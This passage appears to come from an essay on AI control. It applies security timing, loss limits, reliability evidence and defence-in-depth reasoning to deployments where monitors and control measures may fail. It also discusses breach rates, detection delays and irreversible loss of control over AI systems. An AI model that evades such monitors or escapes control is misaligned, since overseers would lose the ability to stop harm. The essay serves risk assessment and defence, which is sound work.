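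The time an intruder spends getting through barriers helps guards only if the alarm has already sounded. *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military building guide, gives an example in which an intruder climbs a fence, crosses open ground, breaks through an outer door and a hardened inner one, and then works for three minutes inside. The whole attack takes about 8 minutes 39 seconds. If the alarm sounds when the intruder starts on the outer door, at least six minutes remain, so guards who need five minutes to respond will arrive in time. With the same walls, if the first alarm comes from a motion sensor inside, only three minutes remain and those guards will arrive too late.

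This makes slow detection especially harmful for AI control. OpenAI took 11 days to detect the activity that reached Hugging Face, so even responding within an hour of detection, as AISI did after its own alert, would have made little difference to the exposure.

Meeting the condition on average isn't enough either. Suppose the protection lasts ten hours on average and detection plus response takes one hour on average, with both times following exponential distributions. The attacker still finishes first in one case out of 11. If defenders also miss 10% of attacks entirely, about 18% succeed. Attacks that begin at a rate of 5% a year would then cause completed breaches at about 0.9% a year, which is a useful improvement but still far above 0.02%.

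### Loss limits and recovery

Schwartau's question about how much an attacker can do in the available time suggests another defence, which is to limit how fast an attacker can do damage. If thieves can move $1 million a minute and the exposure lasts ten minutes, they can take $10 million. A limit of $500,000 an hour, enforced by a separate system, cuts that loss by at least 95%, even though a break-in is just as likely.

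Reducing the possible loss a hundredfold lowers the average loss as much as reducing the hazard a hundredfold, and it is much easier to check. Testers can try to exceed a spending limit in an afternoon, whereas confirming a hazard of 0.02% a year by observation would take unreasonably long. However, the limit has to work during the breach, so it must be out of the attacker's reach and must not fail for the same reasons as the other layers.

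Which measure matters depends on whether recovery can undo the harm. A system that suffers one breach every 20 years and takes a week to restore is available 99.9% of the time. That might be excellent for an online shop, but it is irrelevant for a system guarding a secret, because restoring the computers doesn't make the information secret again. Limits and recovery therefore help most when harm accumulates gradually or can be undone, and least when the first breach does all the damage.

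### Three positions on relying on control

People can accept these calculations and still disagree about whether to rely on AI control. Littlewood and Strigini described a similar choice for safety-critical software in 2011. When nobody can show that a system meets its target, its owners can deploy it with limited confidence, not deploy it, or accept a lower target, at least at first. They argued that accepting a lower target is a social and political decision about risk, and that engineers should not disguise it as a technical finding.

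#### Control for a limited period

Those who see control as a temporary measure, needed only until developers have better ways to make AI systems safe, can argue that a breach is less likely over a short period. At a hazard of 0.5% a year, one deployment has a 99% chance of lasting two years without a serious breach.

Running many deployments can cancel this advantage. If each of a hundred deployments has a 0.5% chance of failing per year, the chance that all of them last two years is 37%. The six-month steps that Rushby and colleagues describe work best when the number of deployments grows slowly enough for the evidence to keep up, but AI developers can add thousands of copies in a day.

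The period also has to end, and formal verification can't yet provide the evidence for ending it. A plan that relies on a short period should state what evidence would be enough and what the developer will do if it doesn't get that evidence. Otherwise, each extension adds exposure that the original calculation left out.

#### Rates too high to rely on

The case against relying on control is strongest when one failure would be irreversible. At a failure rate of 5% a year, at least one of ten deployments would probably be breached within two years, and no plausible amount of testing could prove that the rate was acceptably low. The natural choice is then not to deploy, an option Littlewood and Strigini raise. AISI's pause in its riskiest cyber tests was a small, temporary version of that choice.

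But breach records don't establish that the rate for AI safeguards is 5%. The rough adjustment in the previous section turned a human prior of 1% into anything from 0.06% to 15%. Over ten deployments and five years, the chance that all hold would be 97% at the bottom of that range and less than 0.1% at the top. These numbers alone can't settle whether to deploy, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. Littlewood and Strigini think people who set numerical safety targets for critical systems should have to show that the software meets them. By that standard, uncertainty counts against deployment, though it would favor deployment if critics had to prove that the safeguards were inadequate.

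A developer can also use control without relying on it. A monitor that stops nine attempts out of ten is worth having on a system that will run anyway. It becomes dangerous if it leads the developer to run a system that would otherwise have stayed switched off.

#### One layer whose failure is planned for

The institutional reports of 2026 come closest to this position, with Bengio and colleagues' defence-in-depth and Casper and Mindermann's emphasis on societal resilience.

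According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines did not let designers assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. If a plant needed to be safer than that, the extra safety had to come from something other than the software. An equivalent rule for AI would limit how effective a developer could assume its control measures to be, perhaps to a 90% or 99% chance of stopping an attempt, and require other measures to provide any further safety needed.

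Combining several safeguards makes the best use of weak evidence, since it is much easier to show that a safeguard works nine times out of ten than 9,999 times out of 10,000. But the safeguards must be separate. If the monitor, the access limits and the emergency shutdown all run on the same computers, a single breach could defeat all three.

It also assumes that something can still be done after control fails, which is usually true of a theft of money or a damaged database. After an irreversible loss of control, there may be no later layer of defense, so planning for failure would mean not giving the AI system the access that makes such a loss possible.
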